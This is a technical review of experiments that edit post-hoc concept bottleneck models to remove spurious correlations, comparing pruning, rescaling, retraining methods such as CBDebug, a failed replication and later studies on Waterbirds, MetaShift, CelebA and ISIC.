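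The figures almost certainly cover only the biased class. The test set had 50 images per class, and eight of the ten rows contain only multiples of 0.02, which is one image in 50. The other two rows fit totals of 39 car images and 36 cow images. If so, pruning alone gained a net 10 correct answers out of 475, seven of them in the scenario of cars photographed with cats. Pruning made no difference in two scenarios and lowered accuracy in three. With rescaling, the net gain was 46, and no scenario got worse.

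This makes the rescaling result harder to interpret. Doubling the weights for "legs" and "wood" makes the model answer "table" more often, so accuracy on tables rises whether or not "dog" was causing the errors. Accuracy on tables also would not reflect any stoves and computers that the model now mislabels as tables. A useful control would be to raise the constant for "table" without pruning anything. If that produced the same gain, removing "dog" would explain little of the improvement.

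PCBM-h gained less from editing. Its average rose from 0.657 to 0.672 with pruning and to 0.713 with rescaling, compared with 0.861 after fine-tuning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had expected this, because the residual part can still carry information about the dog after the concept weight is removed.

The paper describes the experiment inconsistently. The backbone is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the main text, but a ResNet-18 in the appendix with the ten scenarios. One appendix gives 50 training images per class and another gives 100, and the two also differ on the training algorithm and penalty settings. These choices can affect how much weight "dog" receives, and therefore how much can be gained by removing it.

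### Finding the concept to prune

Outside a controlled experiment, the user isn't told which concept is spurious, but the concept weights can suggest candidates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined a PCBM for COCO-Stuff, where earlier research had identified objects that often appear together. One such pair was "cup" and "dining table", and both "table" and "dining table" were among the five concepts with the largest weights for "cup". The model also had large weights from "person" to "skateboard" and from "toilet" to "hair drier". Inspecting the weights can only reveal a bias toward concepts in the concept bank.

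Another of the top five concepts for "cup" was "coaster brake", a bicycle part. CLIP's text encoder may have responded to the word "coaster", in which case the concept's vector could point toward things that appear with cups. A user who sees only the name would probably prune the concept as irrelevant, but pruning removes whatever the concept's score measures, which might be useful evidence.

### The user study

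Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models in nine MetaShift scenarios. Each scenario had a biased class, such as keyboards with cats, forks with tomatoes or cars in snow. The models used CLIP's ResNet-50 and text concepts from ConceptNet. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes, the name of the biased class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. They chose which concepts to remove so that the model would do better on that class in the real world. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

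On average, participants removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34.3 seconds. The researchers compared their choices with two automatic methods that removed the same number of concepts. One removed concepts at random from the ten. The other, greedy pruning, repeatedly removed the concept whose removal most improved test accuracy, which requires access to the test data.

The published averages cover only the biased class. The appendix also gives overall accuracy for each scenario, and the last column of the next table is calculated from those figures.

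| Edit to the PCBM | Accuracy on the biased class | Accuracy on all five classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.620 | 0.803 |
| Random pruning | 0.604 | 0.799 |
| User pruning | 0.719 | 0.822 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.824 | 0.799 |

All 30 volunteers' edits raised accuracy on the biased class on average across the nine scenarios, and eight volunteers raised it in every scenario. If accuracy on the other four classes had stayed the same, the 9.9-point gain on this class would have raised overall accuracy by about 2 points, and the actual rise was 1.9. Unlike the controlled experiment, this one therefore gives evidence that the edits did not simply make the model choose the biased class more often at the expense of the others.

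Users achieved about half of fine-tuning's gain on the biased class, but fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy across all five classes, mainly because it did badly in two or three scenarios. In the scenario where beds appeared with cats, overall accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.668. Fine-tuning is therefore not the upper limit that the label "oracle" suggests. Greedy pruning is not an upper limit either, because it picks concepts one at a time and can miss a better combination, and users beat it on the biased class in three scenarios.

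The gain varied widely. For keyboards, accuracy on the biased class rose from 0.520 to 0.787, which accounts for almost a third of the total improvement. For televisions photographed with fireplaces, it rose only from 0.420 to 0.459, while fine-tuning reached 0.880. Pruning, which removes at most ten concepts, cannot add evidence that the model never learned to use.

PCBM-h did almost as well as the PCBM here, rising from 0.642 to 0.736. The residual part limited the benefit of editing much less than in the controlled experiment.

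The task was easier than real debugging because the volunteers knew which class had the problem and had to read only ten concept names. Someone with a 200-class model and no such hint would have to read 2,000. The biases also involved objects with familiar names, such as a cat on a keyboard. A skin lesion model's reliance on the lighting of one clinic would be much harder to diagnose from a list of words.

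### The 2024 replication

Midavaine and colleagues repeated both experiments and could not reproduce the claimed benefits of editing. The next table compares the results from their slides with the original results.

| | Original | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled test, unedited | 0.656 | 0.8637 |
| Controlled test, pruned | 0.686 | 0.8639 |
| Controlled test, pruned and rescaled | 0.750 | 0.8638 |
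| User study, unedited | 0.620 | 0.822 |
| User study, random pruning | 0.604 | 0.741 |
| User study, user pruning | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| User study, greedy pruning | 0.740 | 0.747 |
| Time for user pruning | 34.3 seconds | 36.6 seconds |

People made the edits as quickly as in the original study. But editing had almost no effect in the controlled test, and it lowered accuracy by 8.9 points in the user study.

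The participants' choices are unlikely to explain why the gains did not replicate. Greedy pruning, which checks the test data before choosing each concept to remove, also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in the replication, whereas it had raised accuracy by 12 points in the original study. If even a method that uses the test data could not find a helpful set of concepts to remove, better human judgment would not have produced a gain. The difference must come from the models, the data or how the two teams measured accuracy.

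### What may have differed

A difference in the accuracy measure is the first explanation to consider, because the replicated models start about 20 points higher. The slides do not specify the measure, but the replicated models' starting accuracy of 0.822 is close to the original user study's 0.803 for all five classes and far from its 0.620 for the biased class. If the replication reports overall accuracy, any gain on the biased class would appear only one-fifth as large.

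That would not be enough to hide the original result. A gain of 9.3 points on one class would still raise overall accuracy by 1.9 points, about a hundred times the largest change in the replicated controlled test. The gain could vanish only if the other four classes together lost as much as the biased class gained. That might happen if rescaling merely makes the model choose the biased class more often, but such exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence.

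A simpler explanation for the result of the controlled test is that the replicated models hardly used the spurious concept. If the weight from "dog" to "table" is close to zero, pruning it changes almost nothing and the rescaling factor is close to 1, so all three versions would make nearly the same predictions. There would then have been little bias to remove, and the edit would remain untested. The size of the pruned weight would show whether this happened, and any future test of editing should report it.

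The choice of backbone could have produced such a difference. The code page for the replication, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by dgcnz, gives an editing command that uses CLIP's ResNet-50, whereas the original controlled test used a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP's embedding may separate tables from stoves well enough that the classifier relies less on the dog. The command also runs only six scenarios, with one random seed, while the original test used ten scenarios.

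Using six scenarios instead of ten is probably not important. If the six are the bed and table scenarios, as in a later rerun, the original results for them average 0.640 before editing, 0.660 after pruning and 0.737 with rescaling. These gains are about as large as those for all ten.

The test data may also have differed. With six scenarios of 250 images each, one changed prediction would move the average by about 0.0007. The gain from pruning in the slides is only 0.0002, so the average probably comes from more images or more training runs.

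Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among the problems they met. The README of Yuksekgonul and colleagues does not list MetaShift among the datasets to download or describe a script for editing. The replication team therefore wrote parts of the experiment and split the images itself, and dgcnz makes that split available. Two teams following the published description could easily have ended up with different models, especially since it contradicts itself on the backbone and the number of training images.

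None of this explains why pruning did so much damage in the replicated user study. Random pruning lowered accuracy by 8.1 points in the replication, but in the original study by only 1.6 points on the biased class and 0.4 points overall. Rescaling might explain the difference. If the original study restored the total weight after each edit and the replication did not, the biased class would have stayed competitive with the other classes only in the original. This is only a guess, because the slides give a result with rescaling only for the controlled test, and the original description of the user study does not mention it. The simplest check would be to apply the same choices to both sets of models, but privacy law prevented the replication team from publishing its participants' choices.

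### Pruning again in 2026

Bénard and colleagues reran the controlled test in 2026 with six scenarios. They trained a linear bottleneck and their own curve-based Hoeffding bottleneck, and limited each to an average of ten concepts per class. They then set the contributions of the spurious concepts to zero, without rescaling. The figures below show overall accuracy.

| Class, with its companion in training → in testing | Linear, unedited | Linear, pruned | Hoeffding, unedited | Hoeffding, pruned |
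| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed, cat → dog | 0.906 | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Bed, dog → cat | 0.918 | 0.774 | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| Table, books → cat | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| Table, books → dog | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Table, cat → dog | 0.822 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Table, dog → cat | 0.832 | 0.772 | 0.836 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.850 | 0.781 | 0.848 | 0.831 |

Pruning did not improve the linear model in any of the six scenarios. The unedited average of 0.850 is also close to the replication's 0.864, which supports the idea that the replication measured overall accuracy.

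The whole loss in the first row came from beds, the class that the edit was meant to help. The linear model recognized 78% of beds before the researchers pruned "cat" and none afterward. The other four classes stayed the same or improved slightly. The Hoeffding model lost only 5 points on beds, from 87% to 82%.

Before pruning, the linear model found 78% of the beds in test photographs that showed dogs instead of cats, which counts against Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that it had relied entirely on the shortcut. Its "cat" score must have contributed something to "bed" even when no cat was present, perhaps because dogs also raise the score, or because it is fairly high even for images without cats. Pruning removed that contribution from "bed" and left every other class at full strength. Rescaling is supposed to correct this imbalance, but the rerun did not test it. The rerun is therefore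 strong evidence against pruning alone, but not against the edit that worked best in the original experiment.

The same researchers also pruned a CIFAR-10 model, with no change between the training and test settings. They removed 13 concepts that clearly did not belong to their classes, such as "fender" for "dog" and "radiator" for "cat", and the linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. They found only five such concepts in the Hoeffding model, and removing them lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. Volunteers in the original user study were advised to remove concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. Following that advice would have reduced this linear model's accuracy, because the weights had been fitted together and the odd concepts were compensating for errors elsewhere in the sum. For similar reasons, Enouen and Galhotra retrain the model after removing concepts,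 and later tests on datasets such as Waterbirds compare pruning with and without retraining.

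## Why can removing a concept leave the spurious correlation in place?

Pruning a concept's weight removes one term from the classifier's sum, but the user wants the model to stop relying on what the concept refers to. Other concepts may carry the same signal, in which case the classifier still uses the spurious correlation. Or the classifier may have relied so heavily on the pruned concept that little remains to tell the classes apart. Enouen and Galhotra give both problems as reasons to retrain a model after removing concepts.

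### When another concept carries the same signal

Suppose "water" has the concept vector (1, 0) and "beach" has (0.8, 0.6), two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Moving a bird from a field to a lake adds (1, 0) to the photograph's embedding, which raises the "water" score by 1 and the "beach" score by 0.8. If the "waterbird" class has a weight of 1.5 for "water" and 1 for "beach", the lake raises the "waterbird" score by 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. After a user prunes "water", the lake still raises it by 0.8, about a third of the original effect.

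Rescaling the other weights makes this worse. If "waterbird" also has a weight of 1 for "hooked beak", the remaining weights add up to 2, so the rescaling factor is 1 + 1.5/2 = 1.75. The lake then adds 1.4. Retraining on the same photographs can restore the whole effect, because a weight of about 2.9 on "beach" again adds 2.3.

More generally, let r be the removed concept's vector, with length one. A step of length one along r changes a class total by

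Σ wᵢ(cᵢ · r)

where the sum runs over the remaining concepts. It is zero only if those concepts are perpendicular to r or happen to cancel. A bank that contains "sea", "harbor", "lake" and "beach" is unlikely to satisfy this after losing "water" alone.

A more thorough edit takes the direction out of the embedding before computing any score:

f′ = f − (f · r)r

The lake's (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), so it no longer affects any concept's score. But "duck" and "webbed feet" also lose whatever they share with "water". A lake may not shift a real embedding exactly along the vector for the word "water", and then some of its signal survives the edit.

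### When the classifier has little else to use

Suppose the total for "waterbird" is 4 times the "water" score plus 0.3 times the "webbed feet" score, and the total for "landbird" is always 2.

| Photograph | "Water" score | "Webbed feet" score | "Waterbird" total | Total after pruning "water" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
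| Landbird on water | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unedited model classifies the photographs by background, so it gets the two birds in their usual setting right and the other two wrong. After pruning, every "waterbird" total is below 2, and the model predicts "landbird" for all four photographs.

The scores still separate the birds, and lowering the constant "landbird" total from 2 to 0.15 would make all four answers correct. The edited model fails because training set that constant for totals that included "water". In practice, resetting the constant would recover less accuracy, because training does little to improve the weights for feet when the classifier can rely on water. The MetaShift model that recognized no beds after losing "cat" probably failed in this way.

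### Six users edit a PCBM

Enouen and Galhotra tested removal and retraining with six computer science graduate students. They trained three PCBMs on Waterbirds and three on MetaShift, all with a large CLIP backbone, and two students edited each model. The Waterbirds concept bank combined general words for colors, textures, scenes and objects with the bird attributes from CUB. The students read the concepts each model used and marked those that seemed spurious. Marking a concept removed it for every class. The MetaShift task was to tell cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut, so its results are not comparable with the earlier results for beds and tables.

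The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three models for the first row and six editing sessions for the others.

| Version of the PCBM | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Concepts removed | 61.2 ± 18.8 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 89.0 ± 4.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
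| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9 ± 2.8 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 93.1 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Removed, then reweighting only | 80.0 ± 8.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| Removed, then augmentation only | 64.5 ± 4.8 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 93.4 ± 1.0 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on both datasets. The standard deviations are larger than the drops, so some sessions lowered it much more than others. On Waterbirds, even average accuracy varied by almost 19 points between sessions. This would be expected if some edited models predicted "landbird" too often and others "waterbird", because most of the birds are landbirds and predicting "waterbird" too often therefore lowers average accuracy much more.

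Ordinary retraining repaired the damage but helped the worst group only on Waterbirds, and by only 7 points. The concept lists suggest that the retrained models switched to other concepts for the same backgrounds. In one model, the top five concepts for "landbird" originally included "forest" and "tree". After removal and retraining, they included "bamboo", and "water" appeared among the top concepts for "waterbird". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The bank still contained these related concepts, and they still helped predict the labels of the training images.

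The students also disagreed about what to remove. Pairs who edited the same PCBM had an average agreement of 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. When the same students judged image patches from another kind of model, agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%. A phrase such as "green primary color" is harder to judge than an image patch because it could describe a bird or the leaves behind it.

### How CBDebug retrains the classifier

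CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the removed concepts to find training images that contradict the shortcut. It has four steps.

1. Label. For every training image, keep the scores of the removed concepts. A high "water" score marks a photograph as probably showing water, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.
2. Reweight. Give each image a weight that makes the class independent of those scores. A waterbird with a high "forest" score counts for more, and a waterbird with a high "sea" score counts for less.
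3. Augment. Blend pictures of removed concepts into images with low weights, without changing their class labels.
4. Retrain. Fit the sparse linear layer again on the new images and weights, without the removed concepts. The backbone and the concept vectors stay fixed.

The weights come from a method called permutation weighting. Let v be the removed-concept scores of an image and y its class. The method makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the classes among the images, which breaks any link between v and y. It then trains a classifier η to estimate the probability that a pair (y, v) came from the shuffled copy. The weight of an image is

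u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

If η is accurate, this equals P(y)/P(y | v), the overall frequency of the class divided by its frequency among images with the same scores. Waterbirds are rare among land scenes, so a waterbird on land gets a large weight.

For Waterbirds, the ideal weights can be calculated from the group sizes. The next table compares them with the average weights CBDebug produced from one student's choices.

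| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

Without weights, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land and 85% of those on water. The ideal weights would make both figures 23%. CBDebug's average weights bring them to about 9% and 54%, which weakens the correlation but does not remove it. The concept scores are imperfect labels for the background, and η is an imperfect classifier.

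Unlike ordinary retraining, reweighting also protects against substitute words that the user never marked. If "bamboo" tracks "forest" and the weights break the link between "forest" and "landbird", then "bamboo" is no longer much use as a substitute for "forest". In the retrained Waterbirds model, the top concepts for "landbird" were all bird attributes, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body".

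For augmentation, the method gives photographs with low weights a high probability of being blended. A blended image is 75% original photograph and 25% generated picture of one removed concept, chosen at random. A waterbird over the sea might gain some bamboo, which contradicts the shortcut, or just as easily a beach, which doesn't. This may be why augmentation alone achieved nothing on Waterbirds.

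Most of the Waterbirds gain came from reweighting. CBDebug's worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points lower than that of reweighting alone, but the standard deviations were about 16 points, so this difference means little. CBDebug beat ordinary retraining by 18.7 points, which is about two and a half times the standard error of that difference if the six sessions are independent. On MetaShift, the combination did better than either step alone.

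### A language model as the editor

Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo. They described the task to it and asked whether each concept was spurious, meaning that it was not a physical attribute of the object and could be linked to the class because of dataset bias. This made it easy to add two datasets. The CelebA task was to tell blonde from dark hair, with gender as the shortcut. The ISIC task was to classify skin lesions despite seven distracting features, including rulers, ink markings and dark corners. The last column gives AUROC in percent.

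| Version of the PCBM | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Concepts removed | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 19.9 ± 9.1 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 79.9 ± 0.9 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
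| Reweighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 73.9 ± 5.4 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation only | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 71.5 ± 6.2 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 68.7 ± 4.1 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The language model removed more concepts than the students did. On Waterbirds, removal alone left worst-group accuracy near zero in all three runs, while the results of the students' edits varied.

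The CelebA figures look like another collapse onto one class. An average accuracy of 19.9% on a two-class task is far worse than guessing. Only about 15% of the faces in CelebA have blonde hair, so a model that classified nearly every face as blonde would have roughly this accuracy.

CBDebug raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points, slightly less than reweighting alone, while average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The new model's explanations were not much better, since reducing a model's reliance on gender does not ensure that it will use hair instead. "Male face" and "female face" disappeared from the top concepts, but the top concepts for dark hair were now "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house".

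On ISIC, the unedited model ranked lesions worse than chance, presumably because the correlation between artifacts and diagnosis was reversed in the test images. CBDebug raised the AUROC to 58.0%, but with a standard deviation of 11.6 points over three runs, this is not clearly better than chance. The concept bank may have limited the result, because it combined eight clinical signs with words for textures and had no entry for "ruler" or "ink". The language model could therefore remove only textures that might stand in for them.

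Enouen and Galhotra caution that results for PCBMs depend heavily on the random seed. They also note that their method does not directly handle concepts that are spurious for only one class. For example, someone who wants to stop "snow" from counting toward "wolf" might still need it for "ski slope".

### Bird words that respond to the background

Bénard and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test in 2026 with the same 533 concepts. They again limited the linear and Hoeffding bottlenecks to about ten concepts per class and sorted these by hand into bird features and background. They then either zeroed the background concepts or retrained the model on the bird concepts alone.

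| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, unedited | 0.997 | 0.612 | 0.221 | 0.883 |
| Linear, background zeroed | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 0.996 | 0.745 | 0.352 | 0.773 |
| Hoeffding, unedited | 0.996 | 0.580 | 0.349 | 0.893 |
| Hoeffding, background zeroed | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.117 | 0.361 |
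| Hoeffding, retrained on bird concepts | 0.989 | 0.681 | 0.413 | 0.827 |

Zeroing the background made the Hoeffding model predict "landbird" too often, the same loss of balance as in the webbed-feet example. Accuracy rose for landbirds on water and fell for both groups of waterbirds.

The linear model's result is harder to explain. Its published group scores are those of a model that sorts every photograph by its background without error. Bénard and colleagues call it a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but a model that always answered "landbird" would score 1.000 on both landbird groups and 0.000 on both waterbird groups. It would be strange for a model to become a perfect background detector after losing its background concepts, so the group figures may contain a mistake. The overall score of 0.500 fits either reading, and removal failed in both.

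Retraining on bird concepts improved both minority groups for both models. The linear model still recognized 77% of waterbirds on water but only 35% of those on land, even though every concept it used described a bird. The images in both groups are cutouts of the same kinds of birds, so the 42-point gap must come mostly from the background. Scores for phrases such as "gull-like body" evidently rise when there is sea in the picture. Removing background words will not fix this, because the scores for the remaining words also depend on the background.

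### Cases where removal helped

Bhalla and colleagues edited a linear probe on SpLiCE's sparse word decompositions. In the Waterbirds training set, "bamboo" had the highest average weight of any concept for landbirds, 28 times its average for waterbirds. In the test set, the two averages were nearly equal. They therefore zeroed "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest", "forest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. They give no figures for birds on water, so the effect on landbirds on water, the other minority group, is unknown.

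They also tried to remove a feature completely by zeroing the concepts for glasses and eyewear on CelebA, then tested how well the model could still recognize glasses and gender. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 59% on glasses and from 89% to 85% on gender. When they classified by class names instead of a probe, accuracy fell from 88% to 69% on glasses and from 97% to 96% on gender. The edit reduced accuracy on glasses much more than on gender. It is unclear whether any information about glasses survived, because the paper does not report how common glasses were in the test images.

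Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) report the clearest success in *Discover-then-Name*. They used Waterbirds-100, a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every training image shows a bird on its usual background. Their sparse autoencoder found 8,192 directions in the embeddings of CLIP's ResNet-50, and they kept only the five with the largest weights for each class. For "landbird" these were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the unclear "clic". For "waterbird" they were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing".

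Keeping only the five bird concepts raised accuracy on both minority groups, from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. The other two groups lost less than two percentage points each. When Rao and colleagues instead kept only the other five concepts, accuracy on both minority groups fell below 29%. The bird concepts in this model therefore depended much less on the background than those in the linear bottleneck of Bénard and colleagues.

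Enouen and Galhotra also saw small gains from removal in PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are image patches that it learns during training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 55.0% on MetaShift. Ordinary retraining then erased more than half of each gain, while CBDebug reached 79.4% and 57.3%. Learning from Failure, an existing method that needs no user, reached 75.4% and 56.0%, so the students' choices added only a few points on this network.

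### What separates the successes from the failures

| Model | Concepts available | Concepts used | Training images that break the correlation | Worst reported group, before and after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCBM, edited by students | 533 | roughly 10–30 | 5% | 25.8% → 13.9% |
| Linear bottleneck of Bénard and colleagues | 533 | about 10 per class | 5% | 22.1% → 0.0% |
| PIP-Net | learned from the images | roughly 100–200 | 5% | 71.9% → 74.4% |
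| Probe on SpLiCE | 15,000 | not reported | 5% | 48% → 60% |
| Discover-then-Name bottleneck | 8,192 | 5 per class | none | 57.5% → 71.3% |

Removal worked best on Waterbirds-100, where the correlation in training was complete, and failed for both text-based bottlenecks trained on data with some exceptions. The strength of the correlation therefore cannot be the main difference between these cases, because a complete correlation should make removal harder, since nothing in the training data favors beaks over backgrounds. The strength matters more for retraining. If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, CBDebug has no such images to give a large weight, and only augmentation could supply them.

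Enouen and Galhotra suspect that removing concepts harms PCBMs more than PIP-Net because PCBMs use fewer concepts. The first three rows fit this explanation, but the Discover-then-Name bottleneck used only ten concepts, and removing half of them did no harm. Having more concepts available probably helps because it makes it more likely that some of them detect the object well. But it also means that more words can represent the same shortcut, which is why the SpLiCE edit had to cover every phrase containing "forest".

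Bhalla and colleagues point out that, for a linear probe on the concept scores, setting a concept's score to 0 is equivalent to setting its weight to 0, since their product is 0 either way. Removing the concept's direction from the embedding is a different operation, because it also changes the score of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

Two details of the successful models probably matter more. First, SpLiCE and the Discover-then-Name bottleneck both produce sparse scores that are never negative. A photograph without a forest usually has a "forest" score of exactly zero, so pruning that concept doesn't change its totals. CLIP similarity scores are rarely zero, so pruning a large weight in a PCBM shifts the totals even for images without the concept. Second, the Discover-then-Name classifier has no constant terms. After pruning, it compares the bird concepts for one class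 directly with those for the other, without a leftover constant that was fitted when the background supplied most of the total.

These explanations fit the results, but the studies used different backbones and different words, and none varied one factor at a time. A simple test would be to prune a PCBM and refit only its constants. If worst-group accuracy recovered, the imbalance was the cause. If the model still sorted birds by background, the remaining concepts encoded that information.

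### Other ways to make the edit

A method can avoid overlap between concept vectors by choosing vectors that are perpendicular. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the main directions of variation in a set of image embeddings and rotates them so that each image scores highly on only a few. The directions stay perpendicular, so deleting one leaves the scores on all the others unchanged. Removing the background concepts found this way raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard benchmark for spurious correlations. However, scores on perpendicular vectors can still be correlated. If boats and water usually appear together in the training images, a "boat" score can still act as a proxy for water.

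Another option is to intervene before the final embedding. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trace how concepts in one layer of a vision transformer feed into concepts in later layers. They then intervene on the concepts and connections behind a biased prediction, and report beating existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds. This is more complex than editing a post-hoc bottleneck, which only requires changing a short list of weights.

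Hu and colleagues take a different approach in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, which Enouen and Galhotra cite as a way to remove concepts without retraining. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if its training data or concepts changed. In the simplest form, the estimate is

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹g

where θ holds the current parameters, g is the slope of the training loss after the removal and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. This can save a lot of computation in a large model, but much less in a PCBM, whose final layer is quick to retrain. Since the result approximates ordinary retraining on the same images, it should also be open to the same substitutions, such as "bamboo" for "forest".

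In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models*, Choi and colleagues instead adapt the concept vectors and the final layer to unlabeled images from the setting where the model is used, so nobody has to identify a spurious concept. But because the images have no class labels, the method relies on guesses about their classes, which can repeat the mistakes caused by the shortcut.

The concept bank also limits this approach. Enouen and Galhotra noticed that none of the concepts Choi and colleagues used for Waterbirds separated waterbirds from landbirds well. A user who removed every spurious concept from such a model would have no concepts left that separate the two classes well, so Enouen and Galhotra added the CUB attributes to their own bank.
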